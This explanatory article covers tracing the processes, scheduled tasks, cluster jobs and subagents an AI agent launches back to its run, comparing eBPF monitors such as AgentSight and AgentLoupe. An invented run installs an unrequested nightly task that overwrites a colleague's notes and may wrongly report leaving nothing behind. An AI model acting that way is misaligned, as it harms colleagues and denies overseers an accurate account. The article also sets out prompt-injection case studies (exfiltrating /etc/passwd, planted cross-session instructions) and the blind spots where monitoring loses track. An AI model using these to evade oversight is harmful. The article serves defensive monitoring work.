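# Attributing Spawned Processes, Cluster Jobs and Subagents to the AI Agent That Launched Them

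## What a transcript records and what it misses

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out actions on its behalf, such as running commands, editing files or starting other programs. People use agents to write code, run experiments and maintain servers, sometimes for hours unsupervised. An *agent run* is one execution of an agent on one task, and it has its own identifier. The software around the model usually stores a *transcript* of the run, which lists the prompts, model outputs, requested actions and returned results in order.

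People normally start with the transcript to find out what an agent did, but a command can leave a program running in the background, queue work on another machine or bring in a second agent, and most of what follows happens outside the transcript. A *side effect* is a change made outside the transcript, such as a new process, a written file, an open network connection or a queued job. *Attribution* means linking a side effect to the agent run that caused it and, where possible, to the particular model output that triggered it.

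### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffolding, assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a *tool call*, a request that the harness do something, such as run a shell command (a line of text that tells the operating system which program to start). The harness carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, which may take hundreds of rounds.

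Each round leaves two records. In Bolin's example, the first holds the tool's name (`shell`), the command (`cat README.md`, which prints a file), the folder to run it in and a call identifier. The second holds the same identifier and the text the command printed. The identifier matches the result to the request exactly, but it doesn't link the request to the command's other effects. A command that rewrites a thousand files and prints nothing leaves an empty result. Bolin points out that an agent's output can include changes its tool calls make to the machine as well as its messages, and that the main product of a coding agent is often the code it leaves on disk.

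Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps much the same record. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. It also takes snapshots of files so that the user can undo changes. Anthropic's documentation of these checkpoints warns that they cover only edits made with the harness's own editing tools. They miss changes made by shell commands and usually miss edits by subagents. A call to an editing tool identifies the file to be changed, but when the agent runs a shell command, the harness only passes text to another program and gets text back.

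A transcript can record even less about commands that run in the background. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, when Claude Code runs a command in the background, the tool call returns a task identifier at once and the command's later output goes to a file. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* documents similar behaviour in another agent product. If a job is still running when a time limit expires, the tool returns the output so far with a notice, and the job continues. In both cases, that call's result in the transcript omits what the job did after the call returned. Questioning the model afterwards may not help much, because an agent may be unable to observe all the logs of the code it has executed, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists among the causes of agent failures.

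A transcript can also contain a request for something that never happened. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026), a paper on a system for recording agent activity, stresses that a declared shell command does not prove that the corresponding process ran.

### Processes, the kernel and eBPF

A program is a file of instructions, and a process is one execution of it, so two people who open the same text editor are running one program in two processes. Arch Linux's manual page *credentials(7)* gives the basic rules for Linux. Each process receives a unique process identifier when another process creates it through an operation called fork. The creator is the parent and the new process is the child, which can look up its parent's identifier. A process can also switch to a different program and keep its identifier. When an agent asks for `python train.py`, the harness typically starts a shell, and the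 shell starts Python. These parent and child links form the *process tree*. The system reuses identifiers after processes end, so an investigator also needs a process's start time to identify it.

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls how processes share the hardware. An ordinary process has to make a *system call* to the kernel to open a file, start another process or connect to a network. This is convenient for record-keeping because programs make the same kinds of system call whatever language they are written in and whether or not their authors considered logging.

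eBPF is a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel. These programs run when the kernel or an application passes a hook point, for instance a system call or a network event, according to the *eBPF Documentation*. The kernel checks each program before loading it and, as Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, explain, rejects any for which it cannot establish properties such as valid memory access and bounded control flow. Loading also requires special privileges. A monitor attached to the hook for process creation can note the numbers of parent and child each time and hand them to an ordinary program, which builds the tree. Recording process, file and network activity from the operating system, and not from the agent's software, is *system-level capture*.

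### Run R-17, an invented example

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out which of four learning rates (a setting that controls how far each training step changes a model) works best for a small image classifier. The harness labels the run R-17. The agent starts downloading a test set in the background and installs a nightly task on the researcher's workstation to rebuild a page of results at 02:00. It then submits four training jobs to a shared cluster, where a *scheduler* (software that accepts jobs and starts them later) finds machines for them. While it waits, the agent checks the queue so often that its context, the text the model works from, fills up and the harness summarises it. When the jobs finish, the agent hands the evaluation to a *subagent*, a second agent with a separate context. R-17 reports a winner at 18:40 and ends.

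Leaving out the checks on the queue, the tool calls of the whole afternoon come to this:

| Request in the transcript | Result in the transcript | Effects that the transcript omits |
|---|---|---|
| Run `fetch_testset.sh` in the background | Task identifier `b1` | A download program and an unpacking program, both started by the script; a connection to an outside server; 12,000 image files |
| Add `build_report.py` to the nightly schedule, at 02:00 | No output | A new process every night after the run has ended; a results page that each of these processes overwrites |
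| Submit `train.py` four times, once per learning rate | Job numbers 5101 to 5104 | Four processes on other machines; the models and logs they write; the computing time they use |
| Subagent: evaluate the four models and name the best | "0.001 is best, with 91% accuracy" | Every command the subagent issued, including a change to the evaluation script |

The summary comes between the third and fourth requests and reads, "Test set downloaded. Jobs 5101 to 5104 queued. Evaluate when finished." It omits the nightly task. In Claude Code, the original messages would still be in the stored transcript, as Anthropic notes, so an investigator could find the line about the task. But the model continues from the summary, and if the researcher asks at 18:00 whether the run has left anything behind, its answer may well be no. In Codex, the replacement text also includes an encrypted item, according to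 Bolin, so an investigator may not be able to read everything the model was working from.

How long each effect lasts depends on details that the table does not show. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stops background tasks when it exits and, on macOS and Linux, also stops processes that have detached from the shell that started them. If the user sends the session itself to the background, the tasks keep running. A harness with no such clean-up would leave an unfinished download running. The nightly task would survive whether or not the harness cleans up, because the operating system's scheduler starts it at 02:00. For the evaluation, Anthropic says that a subagent's tool calls stay out of the main agent's context and that only a summary comes back. A harness may well store the subagent's transcript somewhere, in which case R-17's record is missing the link to it.

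### Four meanings of "who did this?"

At 02:00 the next morning, `build_report.py` overwrites a page where a colleague had written notes. The colleague asks who did this, and the question has at least four reasonable answers.

One answer is a program, a Python process running `build_report.py`, whose parent is the scheduling service. The operating system can supply this answer if someone was recording. Another is agent run R-17, which ended more than seven hours earlier and can't be reached by following the process tree back. A third is the model call (one query of the model and its output) that requested the new line in the schedule. An investigator needs this answer to read what the model had in its context when it produced the request. The last is a person or authority: the researcher who set the task and whose account the process runs under, and perhaps someone else who approved the command.

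Wong and Chen observe that a subagent may share a process with the agent that launched it, and that two agents may issue commands through the same program, so a process number does not identify an agent. An account name does not identify one either, because R-17's four jobs and any jobs the researcher submits by hand appear on the cluster under the same user.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats responsibility as a chain that runs from user to agent to skill (a packaged add-on) to tool to service, sometimes with a human approval in between. In one example, an agent delegates a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not the delegation or the choice of skill, so it shows the immediate executor without the rest of the chain. The paper defines *attribution completeness* as the fraction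 of actions whose full chain is preserved in the record.

None of this shows whether the nightly task was allowed. Nian and colleagues distinguish between what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. Each question needs different evidence. If the laboratory requires approval for new scheduled tasks but the record has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the record whether R-17 broke the rule, even if the rest of the chain is sound. Permission does not establish cause either, since a credential that lets R-17 write to the results page is not evidence that it did. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime that makes the same separation. The runtime records the links from a model call through tools to human decisions and marks missing evidence, but it never uses the resulting graph as authorisation.

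Attribution can identify the model call where an investigation should start, but explaining why the agent acted takes other material, such as its written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an incident into faults in how developers built the system, conditions in its surroundings, and errors in how the agent understood or carried out the task. R-17 might have installed the nightly task because the researcher's request was vague, because a web page contained planted instructions, or because it made a mistake.

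### Provenance tags and system-level capture

There are two broad ways to recover the missing links. One is to attach a *provenance tag*, which identifies the originating run, to each process, file, job, message or credential the run produces. The harness could put "R-17" in the name of each cluster job, in the settings that each process passes to its children and in a comment on the schedule line. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a paper on a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer, describes a record organised by run. For each action, the record lists the tool and its inputs, the time, the run, the model in use, and the files read and written, each with a fingerprint of its contents (a short value computed from the file, which changes if the file does). A user can trace a file back to the run that made it.

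Tags keep processes connected to the task, even across machines. Engineers of large web services have long done something similar by passing a request identifier from server to server. But a tag is passed on only if software copies it. If a script starts its child processes with a clean set of settings, or a scheduler doesn't forward the settings to the machine that runs the job, the tag is lost without any sign that it existed. A program can also carry the wrong tag, either by accident or because someone put it there deliberately.

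System-level capture does not need this cooperation. Cui and colleagues tested a case in which one process affected another through a file. The application's own trace did not contain this causal chain, but their eBPF monitor reconstructed it from kernel events. The developers designed this single controlled scenario themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often such a monitor would succeed on ordinary work. The monitor added 0.2 to 3.5% to running time on the workloads they tried. A collector that is easier to build can slow workloads more. Wong and Chen measured a portable collector that takes periodic snapshots of the running processes. It lengthened three workloads by medians of 62.3% to 408.8% and still missed processes that started and ended between snapshots. The two studies used different workloads, so their figures are not directly comparable.

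The kernel does not record the task a process serves. Its records for the cluster jobs would show four Python processes running `train.py`, with their process numbers, files and connections, but would not include the learning-rate comparison or the run name R-17. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes transcripts as intent without action and kernel records as action without intent.

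Without tags, an investigator has to match the two records by inference. Picking the process that started closest in time to the tool call is unreliable when several agents are at work, so Wong and Chen use a stricter rule. For a declared command *s*, their software collects the set *K*(*s*) of observed processes that started within a short window (three seconds by default) and have a compatible program name or arguments. If *K*(*s*) contains exactly one process, the software links it to the command and marks the link as inferred. Otherwise, it makes no link. In their tests, the software made no link when several processes fitted, as intended. But when the true process was missing from the record and a single lookalike remained, it linked the command to the lookalike.

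Wong and Chen defend this caution by arguing that a false attribution can do more damage than an admitted unknown, since it can blame one agent for what another did. That seems right for assigning responsibility, but someone who only wants to find and stop everything R-17 left running might prefer a list that is too long. Cui and colleagues deliberately lean toward including too much. When a child process ends, their monitor links it back to its parent whether or not any data passed between them.

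Matching is unnecessary when the tag survives. If all four training processes carry "R-17", it does not matter that another agent started `train.py` in the same second. If one of them launches a helper program that drops the tag, a kernel record of parent and child processes on that machine is enough to restore it.

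## A background process on one machine: following the process tree with AgentSight

R-17's download is the easiest of its side effects to trace, because it stays on the researcher's workstation and begins almost as soon as the agent asks for it. The process numbers here are invented. The harness (2100) starts a shell (2140), which starts the script `fetch_testset.sh` (2141). The script starts a download program (2142) and, six minutes later, an unpacking program (2188). The transcript contains only the command and the task identifier `b1`.

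### What a child process inherits

A new process begins as a near-copy of its parent. According to Linux man-pages' *fork(3p)*, the child gets its own copies of the parent's file descriptors, the numbers through which a process refers to its open files, and these copies refer to the same open files. If the harness opened a file to collect the output of `b1`, then the shell, the script and the download program normally have that file open too. An investigator can then find all three by listing the processes that have the file open, without knowing which process started which. A program can close or redirect its output, though, so a process that doesn't have the file open may still belong to R-17.

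The operation that creates a child process also returns the child's number to the parent (Linux man-pages, *fork(2)*). The harness therefore has the number 2140 when it starts the shell, and could store it with the start time beside `b1` in the transcript. This would add almost no overhead and would give an investigator a starting point in the process tree. Following the tree from there can be harder, because parent links change.

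### When the parent exits

Suppose shell 2140 exits as soon as it has started the script, as often happens with background commands. Linux then gives the orphaned script a new parent. Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2024) explains that this is the nearest living ancestor registered as a *subreaper*, a process that adopts orphans among its descendants. If there is none, process 1 becomes the parent. Someone who lists the running processes at this point sees a script that appears to belong to the system's service manager. The download program still has the script as its parent, but the parent links no longer connect either process to R-17.

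Many services normally detach from whatever started them by forking twice, which leaves them under process 1. According to the Linux kernel's *prctl* commit message, a service manager then loses all information about them once process 1 cleans up after them. Kernel developers added the subreaper setting so a manager could remain the parent of everything its services start.

An agent harness can use the same setting. If process 2100 registers as a subreaper before it runs any commands, the orphaned script becomes its direct child and remains visibly part of R-17, although the link through shell 2140 is gone. When the harness exits, the script moves up again to the next subreaper or to process 1.

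A monitor that records each process at its creation has the original parent link and does not need the current one. It can still identify the wrong parent when a process exits. Cui and colleagues, whose monitor links each exiting process to its parent, list this as a known error because the parent at that moment may be a subreaper such as systemd, the usual Linux service manager, rather than the original parent.

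A separate problem is that the kernel reuses process numbers. It draws them from a finite range and starts again when it reaches the end, so by evening the number 2142 may belong to a program unrelated to R-17. Cui and colleagues built two versions of their monitor. One keeps its marks in a table indexed by process number and has to delete each entry when the process ends, or the next process with that number could be marked by mistake. The other attaches the mark to the kernel's own object for the process, which the kernel frees when the process ends. Both slowed the test workloads by similar amounts, so there seems to be little reason to prefer the table unless the kernel is too old for the alternative.

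### Control groups

A *control group* is a set of processes that the kernel manages together, mainly to limit their use of memory and processor time. It is useful for attribution because a new process inherits the group of the process that forked it and stays associated with its group even after it exits, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*. Its parent's exit does not change its membership. systemd has long relied on this. In the older version of the feature, as the Linux man-pages' *CGROUPS(7)* describes, systemd keeps a set of groups with no resource limits, solely to track services and user sessions.

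For the download, the harness would create a group named `R-17` and put shell 2140 in it before the shell runs anything. The script, the download program and the unpacking program would then all start in that group. Even after the shell has exited, the unpacking program's entry in `/proc` (the folder where Linux provides information about running processes) still lists `R-17` as its group. Groups can contain other groups, so the harness could also create one for each command, such as `R-17/b1`, to link each process to its tool call as well as its run.

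This also suits someone who only wants to clean up after an agent. One file lists the group's current members, another changes when the last one exits, and the kernel can freeze every process in the group and its subgroups at once.

Group membership has limits as a record. A process with the right permissions can move another process to a different group by writing that process's number into the new group's member list. The list also shows only current members, so an investigator who checks the next day finds the group empty or gone, and can recover past membership only if a monitor stored the group's name with each event as it happened. The kernel documentation also warns that the same process number can appear twice if the kernel reuses it while someone is reading the list.

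### Work handed to a service that is already running

Neither a subreaper nor a control group helps with a process that was never a descendant of the agent. Suppose `fetch_testset.sh` uses the container software Docker to unpack the images inside a *container*, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The script's `docker` command is only a client. The Opensource.com article *Podman* explains that the client sends a request to the Docker daemon, a service already running in the background, and the daemon creates the container. The unpacking program is then a descendant of the daemon, so R-17's process tree ends at the client.

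The effect appears in Linux audit, the kernel's system for logging security-relevant events. Audit relies on a login identifier, which a process receives when a user logs in and its children inherit. Nobody logs in to start the Docker daemon, so the daemon and its containers have the value 4294967295, meaning "unset". If the unpacking program overwrote something important, the audit entry would not even identify the researcher's account.

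One remedy is container software that has no daemon. Podman starts each container as its own child, so audit can connect activity inside the container to the user who started it, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Managing containers with Podman*. The container would also begin inside R-17's process tree and control group. An administrator can also forbid any change to a login identifier once the system has set it, but this blocks some legitimate work. A mailing-list thread, Red Hat's *Current problematic cases with immutable loginuid* (2021), gives the example of a user who starts a second remote-login server for debugging and then needs to log in through it as somebody else.

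The other remedy is for the daemon to record who made each request. Ghosh (2015) asked Red Hat for this, and a developer replied that version 1.9 of Docker would log users' actions separately from activity inside the container. An example record that a user posted to Red Hat Bugzilla in 2017 contains the daemon's own login identifier, which is unset, along with the requesting user's number (1000) and account name, the operation and the container's identifier. An investigator could use such a record to trace the container to the researcher, but would still need something to identify the run, R-17. The script could provide this by labelling the container with the run's name when it makes the request.

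Attribution is harder when one process serves many clients at once. Anand's *Auditing MCP Tool Calls at the Kernel Level*, a set of conference slides from June 2026, considers servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. One server process may handle requests from hundreds of models, so even a complete list of its actions doesn't show which request caused each one. Anand proposes that the server write the request's identifier into a table that eBPF programs can read, and that one of those programs copy the entry to every child process when it is forked. In the slides' example, server process 12345 handles request `req-42` and starts process 12400, which opens a file it had no reason to open, and the table links 12400 back to `req-42`. The slides describe one entry per server process, so two requests that arrive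 together would overwrite each other's entry unless the server keeps a separate one for each, perhaps by thread. Anand doesn't report how often the method links a process to the right request.

R-17's nightly task and its cluster jobs also start through services that were already running, the task after a long delay and the jobs on other machines. The download, without the container, stays within the agent's own process tree, where AgentSight works best.

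### How AgentSight collects events

AgentSight is an open-source monitor that Zheng and colleagues described in August 2025. It needs no changes to the agent because it observes the kernel and the network connection to the model, which any agent has to use to interact with the outside world.

TLS encrypts the traffic between a harness and a model provider, so a recording made on the network would be unreadable. But the harness passes plain text to an encryption library before sending it, and receives plain text back from the same library. In OpenSSL, a common encryption library, the harness does this by calling `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`. AgentSight attaches an eBPF program to both functions and copies the text that passes through them. Models usually send their responses in small pieces, which AgentSight reassembles into complete responses. For R-17, this gives the response that contains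 `fetch_testset.sh` and the time it arrived.

A second eBPF program records program starts, which AgentSight uses to build the process tree, and system calls such as those that open files and make network connections. A raw event may identify a file only by its descriptor, which has no meaning outside that process, so AgentSight looks up the full path.

A busy computer produces more of these events than anyone could store or read, so AgentSight filters them inside the kernel. It starts with the agent's process, adds each new descendant, and discards events from every other process. Because the filter follows processes from their creation, it should keep tracking the orphaned script after the kernel gives the script a new parent. It would miss the unpacking program in the Docker example, where AgentSight would record only the `docker` client starting and contacting the daemon.

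### The three linking signals

The filtered events all come from the agent's process tree, but the agent may have made hundreds of tool calls, so AgentSight uses three signals to link an event to a particular model response. It uses *process lineage* to trace the event back to the agent through the process tree. It uses *temporal proximity* to find events that occur within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response. It uses *argument matching* to find text from the response, such as a file name, web address or command, in the arguments of the system calls that follow.

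Suppose `fetch_testset.sh` starts 60 milliseconds after the response. Its lineage runs from the script (2141) through the shell (2140) to the harness (2100), so the event belongs to the agent. The event also falls within even the shortest time window, and the script's name appears in both the response and the program's starting arguments. All three signals agree, so an error is unlikely unless the agent ran the same script twice in quick succession.

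The script's own children are harder to place:

| Event | Delay after the response | Lineage | Time window | Argument match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_testset.sh` starts | 60 ms | Yes | Yes | Yes, the script's name |
| The download program starts | 140 ms | Yes | Only if the window is longer than 140 ms | No, the web address is in the script and not in the response |
| The unpacking program starts | 6 minutes | Yes | No | No |

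Lineage is the only signal left for the unpacking program. It is enough here because the program's parent is the script, which is already linked to the right response. Zheng and colleagues don't state a rule for such cases, or for cases where the signals point to different responses. They claim that the three signals together establish cause definitively, but when describing the software, they call the linking heuristic. The second description is more accurate.

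The time window can fail even for the first event. Many harnesses ask the user to approve a command before running it, which usually takes longer than half a second. If the researcher took ten seconds to approve the download, the script would start well outside the window, and another child process of the agent might start inside it.

Argument matching depends on the text in the response reaching the program unchanged. Shells often change it, for example by expanding a pattern such as `*.tar` into a list of files before the program starts. On Windows, PowerShell can alter arguments that are empty or that contain spaces, backslashes or double quotes when it starts another program. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) found 11,982 calls with such arguments in 199 recorded agent sessions, though not all of them were necessarily altered. AgentSight's kernel capture runs on Linux, so the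 Windows figure doesn't apply to it directly, but it suggests that exact text matching would miss a fair number of real links.

After linking responses to events, AgentSight sends the assembled trace to a second language model, which checks it for signs of attack or malfunction and returns an explanation with a confidence score. This output may help a reader decide which traces to look at first, but it is not further evidence that a given response caused a given event, because the second model works only from the links the first stage produced.

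### What the tests measured

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on one server, running each of three tasks three times with AgentSight and three times without. Working out the structure of a code repository took 3.4% longer with AgentSight, writing tracing scripts took 4.9% longer, and compiling the repository took 0.4% longer, for an average of 2.9%. The 4.9% comes from a difference of 1.1 seconds on a task that took 22.5 seconds, and with three runs that could easily be variation in how quickly the model answered. The compilation figure is probably the most informative for system-level capture, because a compiler starts many processes and opens many files while the model does very little. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, re-measured AgentSight on similar tasks with five runs each and got 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also averages 2.9%.

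In the first of the paper's three case studies, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt led the agent to read `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists the machine's user accounts, and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which covered the attack from the agent's first visit to the web page until it sent the file. The second model gave the trace a high attack score.

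In another case, an agent kept calling a search tool with the wrong arguments, and AgentSight flagged the repetition. This case tests waste detection more than attribution, because an ordinary transcript would show the whole loop.

The last case followed six Claude Code subagents working on one software project and produced 3,153 events after the linking stage. The trace showed some subagents waiting for others because they needed the same files. This is an advantage of recording from the operating system, since a file lock may not show up in any one subagent's transcript.

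None of the three cases measures how often AgentSight links an event to the wrong response or fails to link an event that an agent caused. Merging 521 events into 37 makes the trace about fourteen times shorter, but doesn't show that the merged trace is correct. The researchers also designed the attack themselves and knew what they were looking for. The case with six subagents would have been a good test of accuracy, because subagents can share a process and their responses can arrive within the same half second, so lineage and timing may both fail to separate them. The paper doesn't report how many of the 3,153 events AgentSight assigned to the correct subagent.

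A researcher could set up such a test without much difficulty by running several agents on one machine, having the harness give every command its own control group, and letting AgentSight link the events without access to the groups. Comparing AgentSight's links with the groups would give both error rates, at least for processes that stay in their groups. Until someone does this, AgentSight's links to individual model responses are best treated as leads to check against the transcript. Its lineage records are more reliable because they come from kernel events and involve no guessing.

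### Changes in the 2026 releases

The software has changed a good deal since the paper. In AgentSight 0.2.25, from earlier in 2026, live recording still required Linux, eBPF and administrator rights, but the records had become quite detailed. They covered processes, with their arguments, working folder, exit status and duration; files that the agent created, wrote, renamed or deleted; and the network destinations it contacted. The tool also found encryption libraries built into an agent's own program file. Claude Code carries its library this way, so a monitor that looks only for the system's shared copy would miss its traffic.

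AgentSight 1.0.29, released in August 2026, can do part of its work without eBPF. On Windows, macOS and Linux, some of its commands read the session files that agents such as Claude Code and Codex store. A background service can also monitor continuously and save its records in weekly databases. In a case like R-17, if the service were running and eBPF were available, it would record the download even if the researcher expected no trouble and hadn't thought to trace that run.

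AgentSight's version without eBPF provides weaker evidence. It relies on snapshots of the running processes, which can miss short-lived ones, as Wong and Chen's collector did. It also relies on files written by the agent's own software, although AgentSight's documentation lists the risk of incomplete or altered agent logs as a reason to record from the kernel. For some agents, AgentSight has to use such files. According to the documentation, eBPF cannot capture the model traffic of the code editor Cursor, so AgentSight reads Cursor's local session files.

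Reading session files requires matching each file to a running process. A companion library to AgentSight, *agent-session 0.5.8*, does this and can look up a session from a process number. Docs.rs' *Crate agent_session* lists four sources for a match. Judging by their names, they are a file event that eBPF recorded, a file that the process has open, a recent working folder, and an earlier match that the software keeps. They are unlikely to be equally reliable. An agent that has its own session file open is almost certainly the one writing it, but a shared working folder can't distinguish two agents working on the same project. If the software keeps a wrong match, it will also attribute later events to the wrong session.

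The 2026 documentation repeats the claim of less than 3% overhead and refers to the existing evaluation, but adds no error rates. It warns that the databases can contain prompts, responses, file paths and network destinations, so an organisation that records its agents this way must protect the recordings.

### General-purpose monitors

A laboratory may already have a monitor that records much of this. Falco and Tracee are open-source security tools that watch system calls on Linux, and either could report that a download program started, contacted a server and wrote files. But Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent writing a script to analyse data looks the same in either tool as a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. Cui and colleagues add that Falco and a similar tool, Tetragon, serve different purposes from a provenance monitor and don't pass marks from a process to the files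 it writes and then to whatever reads those files.

Linux audit comes closest to identifying who is responsible, because it records the login identifier. For the download, it would correctly identify the researcher's account, but not the run. Audit can also add high overhead on a busy machine. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes much of this overhead to moving each event from the kernel to an ordinary program. At high event rates, the collector may not keep up.

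These tools can still help with attribution if the harness runs the agent under its own user account, which would at least distinguish the agent from the researcher in the audit log. If the harness also puts each run in a control group, and a general-purpose monitor stores the group with every event, the monitor can show that the download belonged to R-17 without reading any model traffic. To trace the download to the model call, an investigator would still need a separate group for each command, or the shell's process number recorded in the transcript.

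## A scheduled task that runs after the agent exits: labelling files with AgentLoupe

R-17's nightly task runs `build_report.py` at 02:00, more than seven hours after the agent run ended, and overwrites the page that holds the colleague's notes.

The task's process descends from the workstation's scheduling service, not from the harness, so AgentSight would record nothing. Recording the whole machine wouldn't help much to trace the task to the agent, because its events fall hours outside AgentSight's time window.

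The remaining link between R-17 and the 02:00 process is two files on disk that the process depends on: the script R-17 wrote and the schedule it added a line to. But the researcher's account owns both files whether the researcher or an agent wrote them, and an ordinary file doesn't record which program wrote it. A monitor would have to record that R-17 wrote these files and pass this on to whatever uses them later. *Label propagation* does this automatically by copying a provenance tag from a process to whatever it writes, and from there to whatever reads it.

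### AgentLoupe's rules

AgentLoupe is a Linux monitor that Bao and colleagues presented in autumn 2026. Like AgentSight, it uses eBPF to copy model traffic from the encryption library and to record system calls. AgentSight matches the two records afterwards, whereas AgentLoupe gives each new prompt a number, the *chain identifier*, and tracks it as events happen. It does this inside the kernel by copying the number from process to file to process.

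AgentLoupe scans outgoing messages for keywords that mark a prompt to a model. When a process sends a prompt that doesn't continue an earlier one, AgentLoupe labels the sending thread (one of the streams of work inside the process) with the next number in sequence.

A child process inherits its parent's label. When a labelled process writes to a file, AgentLoupe stores the label against the file's *inode*, the file system's record of the file, which renaming doesn't change. A process that later opens or executes the file takes the label. When a labelled process opens a network connection or sends a message, its label is also attached to the socket (its end of the connection). A process that receives a message through a labelled socket takes the label.

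Suppose the researcher's request to R-17 starts chain 88. The nightly task then goes through the rules like this:

| Time | Event | What gains label 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | The harness sends the request to the model | The sending thread |
| Afternoon | The agent writes `build_report.py` | The script's inode |
| Afternoon | The harness starts a shell, which runs the program that edits the schedule | Both processes, then the schedule's inode |
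| By 02:00 | The scheduling service opens the schedule | The scheduling service |
| 02:00 | The service starts a shell, which starts Python | Both processes |
| 02:00 | Python opens `build_report.py` and overwrites the results page | The page's inode |

To answer the colleague, an investigator looks up the last write to the page, finds 88, and lists everything else recorded under 88. The list includes the model's responses, among them the one that requested the scheduled task.

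The investigator still has to pick out that response, because a chain can cover several model calls. In one of Bao and colleagues' case studies, five exchanges with the model shared one chain identifier. R-17 worked all afternoon on one request, so label 88 would probably identify the run but not the model call.

AgentLoupe doesn't let an older label replace a newer one, and it blocks labels from other sessions. If the researcher types a second request into the same session, starting chain 89, and the agent opens `build_report.py` again, the agent keeps label 89. AgentLoupe logs the blocked transfer with a link to 88, so an investigator can still see that work under 89 drew on something from 88.

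The scheduling service is a harder case. If AgentLoupe applies its rules literally, the service gets label 88 when it opens the schedule, and every task it starts afterwards inherits that label, including a disk check that no agent requested. If another agent session adds a task the next day, the guard against labels from other sessions might stop the service from taking the new label, and the second agent's task would then run under R-17's label. Bao and colleagues don't explain how the guards treat a service that reads files from many sessions.

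An administrator could presumably use one of AgentLoupe's user-configurable blacklists to exempt the scheduling service. Python would then start without a label and take label 88 when it opens `build_report.py`. But if R-17 had put its whole command in the schedule line, with no separate script, the exemption would remove the only link to R-17.

### What the tests measured

When Bao and colleagues re-measured AgentSight, they timed AgentLoupe on the same three Claude Code tasks, again with five runs for each setting. They also tested AgentLoupe with propagation switched off, to separate the time added by recording events from the time added by copying labels.

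| Task | Time without a monitor | AgentSight | AgentLoupe, recording only | AgentLoupe, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 167.1 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Writing and checking a monitoring script | 100.4 s | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
| Compiling AgentLoupe | 23.0 s | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

Recording alone adds about as much overhead as AgentSight, or less. Label propagation accounts for the rest, and its share is largest for compilation, where it adds nearly eight percentage points. Bao and colleagues' statement that compilation minimises propagation overhead is true in seconds (1.8, against almost five for each of the other tasks) but not as a proportion of running time. Compilation involves many system calls and little waiting for the model, so it is the best guide to the overhead for an agent that runs builds all day.

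The two case studies test whether a label survives a gap in lineage. In one, an agent installed a malicious scheduled task that opened a network connection after a delay. AgentLoupe produced 165 log entries and connected the later activity to the chain in which the agent had written the script. In the other, one session planted an instruction in a file, and a later session read and followed it. AgentLoupe's 126 log entries formed two chains, which it linked through the file.

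Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight can't make either connection. This follows from AgentSight's design, but they don't report running it on the two cases, and they leave such comparisons in the same environment to future work. They chose both cases because each contains the kind of gap that AgentLoupe should bridge, so the results show that the rules can work but are little evidence of how often they do.

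They nevertheless describe AgentLoupe's coverage as complete and its associations as definitive. Later, they write that they haven't quantified its false-positive and false-negative rates and that labels may still spread too widely. The later statement is more reliable. An event with label 88 does have a recorded path back to chain 88, which is stronger evidence than two events happening close together. But a path made of file openings doesn't prove that anything in those files affected the result.

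AgentLoupe transfers labels when a process opens a file, which could cause both kinds of error. A program that opens a labelled log file only to add a line takes the label without reading anything. A program that already had the file open when the agent wrote to it could read the new text without taking the label. Cui and colleagues' monitor, Agent-Warden, avoids both errors by transferring its mark only when a process successfully reads data.

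AgentLoupe could also miss links when a harness sends the prompt from one thread and writes files from another, because it labels the thread that sends the prompt. Bao and colleagues say that labels pass between threads, but they don't describe how a label would reach a thread that was already running. Agent-Warden keeps one mark for the whole process, so all its threads share it.

Cui and colleagues ran their test 30 times with each of two versions of their monitor on each of two machines, and recovered every expected link in all 120 runs. In the workload they plotted, an unrelated program read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended. But all 120 runs used the same scenario, so they show only that the result is repeatable. The mark is also binary, so it would show that the results page descends from a monitored agent, but not whether it came from R-17 or another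 run.

### Whole-system provenance before AI agents

Most of AgentLoupe's rules are much older than AI agents. *Whole-system provenance* is a record of how the files, processes and connections on a computer came to be as they are. An early system, PASS, built this record into the storage system. In *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems*, Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues (2006) argued that a separate database of file histories can stop matching the files, and that histories get lost in backups and copies unless the storage system manages them together with the files. For a file made by sorting another file, the stored history included the command, the input file, the process's settings and the version of the operating system.

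The operating system HiStar used labels to control information as well as to describe it. It was designed to let users set precise rules about where data may go (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006, *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*). Such rules are hard to write for an agent. As Bao and colleagues point out, adding a line to a schedule is harmless or malicious depending on what the user asked for, and the kernel has no information about that request.

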